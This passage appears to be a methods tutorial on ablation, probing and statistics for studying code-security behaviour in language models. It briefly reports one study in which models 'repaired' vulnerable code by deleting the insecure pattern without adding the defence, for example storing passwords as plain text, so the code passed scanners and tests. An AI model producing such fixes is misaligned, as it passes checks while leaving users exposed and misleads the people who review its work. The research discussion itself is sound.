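A researcher can avoid generating code by giving the model a safe program and a matched vulnerable one, and measuring which it finds more probable. For a program *r* of *T* tokens that follows a prompt *p*, the score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$s(r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

The safe-versus-vulnerable margin is the difference between the two scores, and the effect of the ablation is the change in the margin:

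$$m = s(r_{\text{safe}}) - s(r_{\text{vuln}}), \qquad \Delta = m_{\text{ablated}} - m_{\text{intact}}$$

Yan and Yao used this measure in their study of attention heads. A negative Δ means the intact component favoured the safe program. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total, which would otherwise count against the longer program.

The log-likelihoods in this example are invented. The safe program has 40 tokens and the vulnerable one has 36.

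| Run | Safe program | Vulnerable program | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −20.0 / 40 = −0.50 | −21.6 / 36 = −0.60 | 0.10 | |
| One head ablated | −26.0 / 40 = −0.65 | −22.5 / 36 = −0.625 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| One layer ablated | −80.0 / 40 = −2.00 | −75.6 / 36 = −2.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Ablating the head makes the model assign a higher probability to the vulnerable program than to the safe one. Ablating the layer leaves the margin between them unchanged but makes both programs very improbable. The typical probability per token of the safe program falls from 61% to 14%, so the model has probably lost much of its ability to write code. A reader who saw only the margin might conclude that the layer doesn't matter, so studies should report both programs' scores alongside it.

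Averaging over tokens also makes the effect look smaller in long programs. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of one decisive token by 2, the margin falls by 0.05 in a 40-token program and by 0.005 in a 400-token program. An average over many pairs therefore gives more weight to short programs.

The margin also reflects every other difference between the two programs. In Yan and Yao's dataset, under 10% of the pairs for each CWE differ by a single small edit, and the rest involve restructuring or a substantial rewrite. On pairs with those larger changes, a head that influences naming or the choice of library could shift the margin even if it is unrelated to security.

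The margin takes little compute to measure because the model can score all the tokens of a supplied program in one pass, rather than generating them one at a time. It also has no sampling noise, since the text is fixed. However, the model may never write either program, and it scores each token given the supplied text before it, even where it would have written something else. Ablating a head can therefore shift the margin without changing any program that the model generates.

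Generated programs are closer to what users receive, but the results depend on how the software picks tokens. The unmodified Llama model that Yan and Yao tested wrote code open to code injection on 51.0% of the prompts for that weakness when the most probable token was always picked, and on 35.3% with random sampling. Because this choice alone changed the rate by nearly 16 points, the intact and ablated models need the same settings. A practical compromise is to use the margin to screen many components, then generate code with only the most promising ones ablated.

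### Broken programs that look secure

An empty file has no vulnerabilities. An ablation that stops a model from writing working code will therefore lower *V*, even if the part it removed had nothing to do with security.

Dai and colleagues found the same problem in methods meant to make generated code safer. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder had written a working program with a path traversal flaw. With the CodeGuard+ method, it wrote only the imports and the first line of the function, which passed the security check. Another method, SVEN, turned 47% of the model's working but insecure programs on one benchmark into programs that passed the security check but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues inspected these 69 programs and found that the model had left out the vulnerable code in 75% of them. Across the four methods they tested, this share ranged from 60% to 92%.

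An invented ablation on 50 prompts shows how to detect the problem:

| | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that parse | 48 | 20 |
| Programs flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Programs that work | 35 | 10 |
| *V*, all prompts | 40% | 16% |
| *V*, programs that parse | 42% | 40% |
| Correctness rate *C* | 70% | 20% |
| Joint score *C*(1 − *V*) | 42% | 17% |

The vulnerability rate falls from 40% to 16%, mainly because most of the ablated model's outputs are not valid code. Among the outputs that parse, the rate has hardly changed. The parse rate, the share of outputs that are syntactically valid, takes very little effort to measure and reveals this kind of damage. It does not catch a function that parses but does nothing. Functional tests do, provided they use the same prompts as the security measurement. Dai and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing security and functionality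 on different tasks, which cannot show whether the secure programs work.

Some insecure programs pass both a pattern scan and the functional tests. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, asked language models to repair short programs with known vulnerabilities. In 16% of 131 repairs, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the expected defence. For example, a repair might delete a weak password hash and store the password as plain text. Users could still log in, and a scanner that looks for the weak hash would find nothing. Rashidi checked for defences with text patterns, which may have missed valid but unusual ones. An ablation study can catch such cases by running security tests or checking that the defence is present.

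The joint score *C*(1 − *V*) combines the correctness rate *C* with the vulnerability rate *V*, so an empty program no longer counts as a success. In the invented example, the score falls from 42% to 17%. In Yan and Yao's experiments, adding security hints to the prompt cut the vulnerability rate for unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 11.8%. But correctness fell from 58.8% to 15.7%, so the joint score fell from 20.8% to 13.8%.

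A joint score can also rise when code becomes less secure. For improper certificate validation, Yan and Yao's steering method raised the joint score from 38.8% to 56.0%, but the vulnerability rate rose too, from 5.9% to 7.8%. The whole gain came from correctness, so studies should report *V* and *C* alongside the joint score.

Multiplying the two rates also hides how many programs are both working and safe. If half the programs work and half are vulnerable, the joint score is 25%, but the share that are both working and safe could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Dai and colleagues avoid this by using Secure-Pass@1, which counts the programs that pass every functional test and have no detected vulnerability. With PromSec, GPT-3.5-Turbo's code became more secure according to all three analysers, but its Secure-Pass@1 fell from 32% to 24%. Dai and colleagues also propose a score, SAFE, that gives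 partial credit. A program with no detected vulnerability that passes half of its tests scores 0.38 out of 1.

All these scores depend on how correctness is measured. Yan and Yao asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether programs worked. It accepted 25.5% of the unmodified model's programs on the code injection tasks, while the benchmark's own tests passed 43.1%.

Coherence checks test whether an ablated model still works in general. They include parse rates, functional tests, counts of empty or repetitive outputs, and measures of how well the model predicts ordinary code. At high strengths, one variant of Yan and Yao's steering method produced so many empty strings, repeated tokens and other broken outputs that neither security nor correctness could be scored reliably. A study should treat such a run as a failed measurement, even if its vulnerability rate is low.

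### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a detector flags the intact model's code on 20 of 50 prompts, so *V* is 40%. The standard 95% confidence interval for *n* prompts is

$$V \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}} = 40\% \pm 13.6 \text{ points}$$

or roughly 26% to 54%. The interval reflects the chance involved in which 50 prompts the researchers happened to use.

This formula is unreliable for small tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 28% to 54%. The two methods differ more when the measured rate is near zero. If the detector flags none of 50 programs, the standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to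 7%.

Suppose the ablated model produces 12 flagged programs, so *V* falls by 16 points to 24%. If the researcher treats the two runs as independent samples, the margin of error on this fall is about 18 points. The interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 2, so the fall could be due to chance. With a baseline of 40%, the researcher can distinguish a fall from chance only if the observed fall is about 18 points or more. Even if the true fall were 18 points, about half of such experiments would miss it.

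Blain and Noiseux's published comparison used only 50 prompts. When they added security instructions, the changes for five models ranged from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 2. If the results with and without the instructions are treated as independent samples, none of these changes is distinguishable from noise.

A paired comparison uses the same prompts for both models and looks at how the result changes on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this usually helps. Models tend to agree on which prompts are hard, and pairing removes that shared variation. In the invented test, suppose the ablation makes 10 flagged programs clean and 2 clean programs flagged, and leaves the other 38 results unchanged. The difference is still 16 points, but its standard error now depends on the prompts that changed:

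$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{50}\left[\frac{10+2}{50} - \left(\frac{10-2}{50}\right)^2\right]} = 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the fall is 3 to 29 points, which excludes zero. An exact sign test gives a 3.9% probability that 12 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2. The exact test is safer here because the standard formula also makes paired intervals too narrow in small tests, as Bowyer and colleagues found.

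Pairing does not help if the ablation changes results in both directions on many prompts. If 18 flagged programs became clean and 10 clean ones became flagged, the flagged share would still fall by 16 points, but the margin of error would be about 20 points.

Some of the remaining noise comes from sampling, because a model can write a safe program on one attempt and a vulnerable one on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Researchers can reduce sampling noise by generating several programs per prompt and averaging the results. For a benchmark of 164 coding questions, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

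Programs written for the same prompt tend to share the same flaws, so ten programs for each of 50 prompts provide less information than 500 independent results. Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs, for instance, came from only 108 tasks. The researcher should average the results for each prompt first, then compute the interval from the 50 averages. Prompts that are variants of one task should also count as a group. Generating more programs per prompt cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 50 prompts.

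## How an ablation sweep is built and controlled

In a sweep of hundreds of ablations, some components will look important by chance. Others will look important only because removing almost anything from the same layer does damage. To guard against both, researchers choose components using one part of their data, test them on another, and ablate control components for comparison.

### The procedure

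1. Fix the behaviour, the measure and the replacement value before looking at any results. For example, the behaviour could be choosing a parameterised query over a joined string in Python, the measure could be the safe-versus-vulnerable margin, and the replacement could be each head's mean output.
2. Build matched pairs of safe and vulnerable programs and divide them into two parts. Variants of one task belong in the same part, because otherwise the second part is not really new data.
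3. Rank the candidate components on the first part, either with a cheap score or by ablating each one, and choose which to test.
4. Ablate the chosen components on the second part.
5. Ablate matched controls on the second part too. These have the same number, layers or size as the chosen components, but the researcher picks them without regard to the hypothesis.
6. Report the effect at every point of the sweep with its uncertainty, including the points where nothing happened.

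Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a small sweep on GPT-2 small. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads, one at a time, on 100 examples, chose the five with the largest effects, and measured those five on 100 new examples. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which cuts the word's probability by about a third. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029, and none of 1,000 such sets matched the chosen five. These controls reused the 144 single-head results, so they required no extra runs but don't measure the effect of zeroing five heads together.

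The sweep also exposed a bug in existing ablation code. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed a slice of the product, where every entry already mixes all the heads. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Huang now first tests that the ablation changes only the intended head's slice and that switching it off restores the original output.

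### What to remove together

Sweeps differ in which components they remove at the same time.

| Design | What the researcher removes | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Each component alone | Whether the behaviour needs it while the rest work | Components that can replace one another |
| Cumulative | The top of a ranking, then progressively more | How many removals break the behaviour | Components that the ranking put too low |
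| Complement | Everything except a chosen set | Whether the set is enough | Backups outside the set |
| Layer by layer | One layer, or one direction at one layer | Where the behaviour is vulnerable | Information that later layers restore |

Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show the limits of removing one component at a time. In the circuit, component C makes the model write a question mark, and it reads from two heads, A and B, which both detect user input. C needs only one of these heads in one model, but needs both in another.

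| Intervention | C needs A or B | C needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Works | Fails |
| Remove B | Works | Fails |
| Remove both | Fails | Fails |
| Keep only A and C | Works | Fails |

In the OR model, a one-at-a-time sweep shows no effect for either head. A cumulative sweep detects them only if the ranking puts both near the top, and a ranking based on single removals would put both at the bottom. Keeping only A and C preserves the behaviour, so a researcher might report these two as the complete circuit and miss B.

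The difference between joint and separate effects reveals how two components interact. If *E* is the share of the behaviour that a removal destroys, then

$$I = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

is 1 in the OR model, −1 in the AND model, and 0 if the two contributions simply add up. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) looked for interactions by measuring all 31 subsets of its five top-ranked heads, but 20 heads would have over a million.

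Researchers can also misread such interactions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. It scored joint removals at 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples, where 1.0 means the joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects, and took these scores as a sign of redundancy. But the AND model also gives joint effects smaller than the sum, because once A is gone, removing B does no further harm.

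Real backups are usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the loss, so removing a single component showed only about 30% of its original effect. Researchers can also reverse the experiment by starting from a run on a different prompt and restoring one component at a time to its value on the original prompt. In the OR model, restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that removal alone cannot recover a complete OR arrangement and restoration alone cannot recover a complete AND arrangement. They combine the two methods to tell the arrangements apart.

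A cumulative sweep can suggest redundancy that it has barely tested for. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small while the model completed sentences with one of two names. Removing the 15 features most selective for particular names left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. However, the ten most selective features each responded to a different name, and removing one hardly affected prompts about the other names. So after ten removals, a typical prompt had lost only about one feature that mattered to it. A better test would remove several features for the same name.

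For the complement design, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the faithfulness of a set *C* as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(*C*) is the average measure when only *C* works normally, *m*(*M*) is the full model's value, and *m*(∅) is the value with everything ablated. If the margin is 0.10 in the full model, 0.02 with everything ablated and 0.08 with only *C* intact, faithfulness is 75%. They also compute the same score after removing *C* and keeping the rest, which should be near zero if *C* is complete. In the OR example, this second test would expose the missing head, because B would keep the behaviour going.

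Marks and colleagues tested whether models choose the right verb form on sentence pairs that they had not used to find the circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, about 500 nodes, mostly SAE features, accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 50,000 individual neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the features, because their circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which can carry a lot of information.

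*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) checked for backup circuits by removing the circuit it had found and repeating the search on what remained. It found no strong, compact replacement, though the search could have missed a larger or more scattered one.

In a layer-by-layer sweep, a layer may still matter even if ablating it barely changes the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed a direction that separates Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5-2B. Removing it in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output near 89%, while removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 18%. Later layers may have added the direction back after the earlier removals.

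### Rankings and their biases

Each ranking method favours certain components for reasons unrelated to their effect on the output.

The simplest score is the difference between a component's mean activation on vulnerable code and on safe code. It favours components with large activations and does not account for what later layers do with them. In Munigety's experiment, a feature for the name Sid was 321 times more active when Sid was the right answer than when Sid was the distractor, but removing it lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.34 logits. A feature for Jane was only 19 times more active, but removing it lowered the preference by 1.16 logits. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time, so the result is better evidence that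 selectivity predicts effect poorly than that more selective features have smaller effects.

A ranking can be worse than random choice at finding the heads that affect performance. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked Geneformer's heads by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 did not significantly reduce performance, but removing randomly chosen heads did.

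Probe weights have a different bias because they depend on the scale of the activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, so a neuron whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs a weight ten times larger to contribute as much. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the activations before training the probe. Even then, if two neurons carry nearly the same information, training may split the weight between them or put it all on one.

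Gradients come closer to measuring influence, because a gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when a component changes by a tiny amount. *GoodVibe* used gradients to find what it calls "security neurons". It took code from a dataset of 4,656 matched pairs and had a model label each program 0 or 1 for security. For each neuron, it averaged the absolute value of the gradient of the model's error, and it selected the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer for fine-tuning.

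These scores use only the size of the gradient, so they don't estimate the effect of removing a neuron, which also depends on its activation. Suppose one neuron has a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0.01, while another has a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 2. The first ranks higher, but setting it to zero would change the error by only about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, compared with about 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the second. Because the scores ignore sign, they also group neurons that help the model judge code with neurons that mislead it.

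*GoodVibe* compared its gradient-ranked neurons with others only as training targets. After training on the gradient-ranked neurons, a small judge model rated 87.5% of C++ programs safe on average, compared with 50.0% for activation-ranked neurons and about 35% before any training. Training randomly chosen neurons gave a result 24% lower than training gradient-ranked ones. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion, the random neurons did better than the activation-ranked ones and kept more than half of the improvement. On Java, most of the improvement disappeared with random neurons.

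The comparison supports using gradients to choose where to fine-tune. It doesn't show that the original model relied on those neurons to judge code, let alone to write it, which the ranking task did not involve. An ablation test would set the selected neurons to their mean activations in the original model, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from doing the same to 50 other neurons in each layer.

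### Attribution patching

Attribution patching turns a gradient into an estimate of an ablation's effect. It multiplies the gradient of the measure *m* by the change that the ablation would make, from the component's output *a* to the replacement *ã*:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (\tilde{a} - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect the ablation would have if *m* responded linearly to the component, and it takes much less computation. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 pairs of programs takes 204,800 runs. If the replacement is zero or a known mean, attribution patching needs only one forward pass and one backward pass for each of the 200 programs, and the same passes also cover every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, too many to ablate one by one.

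The estimate fails where the response is strongly curved. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and scores the first higher by 6, giving it a weight of 0.998. An ablation earlier in the model that removed this lead would lower the weight to 0.5. But the slope at a lead of 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015 instead of about 0.5. The curve is also nearly flat for tokens that the head currently ignores, so the estimate can miss them too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight α becomes large only when its score rises by about log(1/α), which is roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001.

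Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of saturation made attribution patching miss many important components, and they corrected it by recomputing the attention weights exactly. They found that the method can also miss a component whose direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the effect through later layers is −0.8, the true total is +0.2. Overestimating the second effect by a quarter makes it −1.0, so the estimated total is zero and the component appears to do nothing.

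In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching estimates to curvature in the rest of the network rather than at the component itself. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% for two tasks and 53% for recalling facts. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

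Their correction adds a term for the curvature:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta, \qquad \delta = \tilde{a} - a$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *m*. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction cut the error from 20% to 8% on choosing the right name, but only from 53% to 51% on recalling facts. On the smaller Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for a single step. Dividing the change into five steps brought the error down to 18%.

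Attribution patching handles redundancy poorly. Chen and colleagues report that linear estimates find none of the connections in an OR arrangement, where either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output, because a small change to A makes no difference while B is working. For SAE features, however, Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate except in the earliest parts of the model.

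Researchers can remove the estimate's false positives by actually ablating the highest-ranked components, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. This doesn't recover components that the estimate ranked too low, so they also ablate random subsets of the remaining components. If ablating even large subsets has little effect, the remaining components are unlikely to include a strong one.

### Matched controls

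The simplest control is a random set with the same number of components. This control is often too easy to beat, because some layers matter for nearly everything a model does.

Four of Huang's five chosen heads were in the first two layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets with as many heads from each layer as the chosen set, excluding the chosen heads. These sets had an average effect of 0.051, compared with 0.029 for fully random sets. The chosen heads still had a much larger effect, at 0.412.

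The heads might still support language processing in general, so Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on simple arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets of heads would show a gap at least as large. In a bigger run, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets would match or exceed it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it. A code security study could run the same check by measuring the heads' effect on pairs of programs that differ in something harmless, such as variable names.

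Components also differ in how much they write to the residual stream. *ObserverBench* (2026) matched each of its eight selected heads with a control head from the same layer that had a similar output norm (the length of the vector a head adds to the stream). It chose the controls without looking at the effects of removing them. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the controls.

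Control sets also need to match the tested set in the size of their contribution, because one strongly active feature can contribute more than dozens of weak ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds each control set by adding features in random order until their combined contribution has about the same length as the tested set's, so the two sets may contain different numbers of features.

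Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used norm-matched pairs to test a method that predicts a feature's role from the model's weights alone. The method flags features whose output directions favour a group of related tokens, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer". They sampled 100 flagged features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to pair each one with an unflagged feature from the same layer that was active at the same position in the same prompt and had a direction vector whose norm was within 5% of the flagged feature's. They found between 51 and 99 partners per layer.

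Liu and Deng then removed each feature and measured the change in the logit of the token that the flagged feature favoured most. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the partners.

An ablation subtracts a feature's direction vector multiplied by its activation, but Liu and Deng matched the flagged feature and its partner only on the vector. They used the prompt that activated the flagged feature most strongly, while the partner only had to be active there, so the flagged feature's contribution was probably much larger. The test token also favoured the flagged feature because it was that feature's own top token. A measure of change across all tokens avoids this second problem, and flagged features still had much larger effects on it. That measure does not correct for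 the difference in activation, but matching the features' full contributions would.

Controls for directions are matched differently. In steering, the researcher adds a vector, so a random vector of equal length is a fair control. *Steering the Language Axis* pushed Qwen towards Chinese this way, and 99.4% of the output's characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. In a projection, every direction is a unit vector, so matching norms does not ensure that the control removes as much as the ablation being tested.

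The amount removed depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the total variance. If the direction under test carries 2%, projecting it out removes about 82 times as much variance as projecting out a typical random direction. A fairer control has equal variance. One way to build it is to take two uncorrelated directions at right angles, *u*₁ with more variance than the target and *u*₂ with less, and mix them:

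$$u = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2, \qquad \text{Var}(u) = \cos^2\theta\,\lambda_1 + \sin^2\theta\,\lambda_2$$

λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances along the two directions, and the researcher chooses θ so that the total equals the variance along the direction under test. If the projection also removes the average, the control should match the average too.

One control is too few, whatever the matching rule. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits a model's weights and compares each edit with a random one whose size differs by at most 2.5%. Its edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases and the random ones in 3.1%, but it used only one random draw for each edit, so its results don't show how much random edits vary. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) zeroed a chosen head of Gemma 4 31B in a system that controls a simulated robot, and success fell from 63% to 10%. Zeroing a control head in the same layer lowered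 success only to 47%, so the drop was 3.2 times as large for the chosen head. Over five training runs the ratio averaged 1.8, and the chosen head ranked fourth in a sweep of all 32 heads in the layer.

### Many comparisons and the best point of a sweep

With a 5% significance threshold, a sweep over 1,024 heads would produce about 51 false positives if no head had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00005. This correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but can also hide many real effects.

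The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The researcher sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N} \times 0.05$$

then reports the first *k* results. When *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* applied this method to 95 tests, 63 remained significant.

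The number of random control sets limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so no head could pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 tests. Passing it would take at least 20,479 control sets. Huang avoided the problem by using the first half of the data to choose five heads and the second half to test them as one group, which required only one test.

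Choices other than which component to ablate, such as the test and the cutoff, also count as comparisons. Bektursun reported that four heads important for non-language tasks also scored highly on a test of copying in English text, with a 0.0013 probability of this happening by chance. But there were three text tests and several cutoffs to choose from. When Bektursun shuffled the scores 10,000 times and picked the best test and cutoff each time, the probability rose to 0.013.

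Choosing the best point of a sweep also exaggerates its effect. Suppose a researcher ablates each of 32 layers, none of which affects the vulnerability rate, and each measurement has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest measured fall will average about 13 points. Real effects are exaggerated too, because the top result is likely to combine a large effect with an error in the same direction. Remeasuring the chosen layer on new prompts removes this bias.

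The bias is small when the measurements are precise. Huang's ranking of heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect on which heads ranked highest.

Tuning a method creates the same bias. *GoodVibe* tried three values each for the number of neurons per layer, the clustering threshold and the length of training, and its standard setting scored highest in all three sweeps, at 87.5%. With 10, 50 and 100 neurons per layer, for example, the averages were 82.9%, 87.5% and 85.8%. If *GoodVibe* chose these settings using the same prompts it used to report the result, 87.5% is probably somewhat too high. A third set of prompts, kept aside until every setting was final, would give an unbiased figure.

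## What a probe shows and what ablating its direction shows

Researchers often choose which direction to ablate by training a probe. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, so the ablation is needed to test whether the model uses it.

### Probes on code security

Wiryadi trained probes on pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions covering four types of weakness: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The main test used publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, from projects absent from the training data. In 147 cases the fix had changed a single function, so Wiryadi could score that function before and after the fix. For comparison, Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and used its probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The table shows how often the vulnerable version scored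 higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Probe | Best of three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The models' written answers were even less useful, because the models gave the same verdict on both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. The probe did better than every prompt on every model, but its advantage over the prompt that let the model reason first was statistically significant for only one of the five models. Wiryadi also reports that in early runs, probes for weaknesses found mainly in C and C++ did no better than chance.

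*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* did find a signal in C. In each of eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, it computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on fixed programs from the average on vulnerable ones. In new pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, the vulnerable one lay further along this direction about 85% of the time, averaged over the models, and 87% to 88% in the best case. But a probe that judged programs one at a time reached an AUROC of only 0.648. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable program scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

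An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose three pairs of programs have these positions along the direction:

| Pair | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| C | 8.1 | 8.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than the fixed one in every pair. But when every vulnerable program is compared with every fixed one, the vulnerable program scores higher in only 6 of the 9 comparisons, an AUROC of 0.67, and no cut-off classifies more than 4 of the 6 programs correctly. Most of the variation in scores comes from what the programs do, which the fix barely changes.

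The direction may also reflect something other than security. Vulnerable programs in the main dataset were 20% longer on average, but length does not explain the AUROC on single programs, which was almost unchanged, at 0.64 to 0.66, after correcting for length. A harder problem is that every pair consists of code before and after an edit, so the direction could partly reflect how edits change code in general. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* acknowledges this and notes that pairs from ordinary refactoring, the obvious comparison, hardly exist for C.

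*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports a probe that separated vulnerable functions from their patched versions with a score of 0.81 to 0.82, although the model's own answers did not separate them. The paper examined 125 pairs in which the patch removed code and concluded that the probe depends on code that patches add. Many patches add a check, so a probe could score well by detecting an extra `if`.

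*DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of five code models to see where the signal is strongest. It reports the probe's confidence and gives the depth of the peak as a share of the model's layers.

| Model | Depth of peak | Confidence at peak | Confidence at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26% | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 29% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
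| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 30% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that methods for training models to write safer code should not rely on the last layer alone. Their method combines the top four layers. With it, Seed-Coder-8B wrote code that was both secure and correct 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% when the method used only the last layer. This result supports the training method more than the explanation, because in three of the five models the probe peaked in the lower third of the network, far below the layers that the method combines. A probe's confidence also differs from its accuracy, since a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time is always correct.

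These studies show that a linear classifier can read security-related information from a model's activations, at least for the languages and weaknesses they tested. The presence of this information is unsurprising, because the model computes its activations from the program, which contains the flaw. That some of it lies along a direction is more informative. Neither Wiryadi nor *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* removed that direction to see whether the model's answers changed.

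### Information that a model does not use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which a probe succeeds perfectly on parts that do nothing. The network adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three internal units, and the output is a weighted sum of their values. For the input (1, 2, 3):

| Unit | What it computes | Value | Weight in the output |
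|---|---|---|---|
| First | *i* + *j* | 3 | 0 |
| Second | *i* + *j* + *k* | 6 | 1 |
| Third | *k* | 3 | 0 |

The output is 0 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 3 = 6. Setting the first and third units to zero leaves the output at 6, because both have a weight of zero, while setting the second to zero changes the output to 0. A researcher who only probed the units would find that the first always equals *i* + *j* and the third always equals *k*, and could wrongly conclude that the network first adds *i* and *j*, and then adds *k*.

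A trained model can hold information that it does not use for a particular task. For example, a model may represent that a query is built by joining strings because this helps it predict the next `+` sign. A probe could then detect the string joining from the activations even if the model did not use that information when asked whether the code was safe.

Geiger and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, an older language model from Google, which they trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Probes could read the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested. But when the researchers swapped in activations from another sentence pair, one location at a time, the answer changed as the relation predicted at only a few locations.

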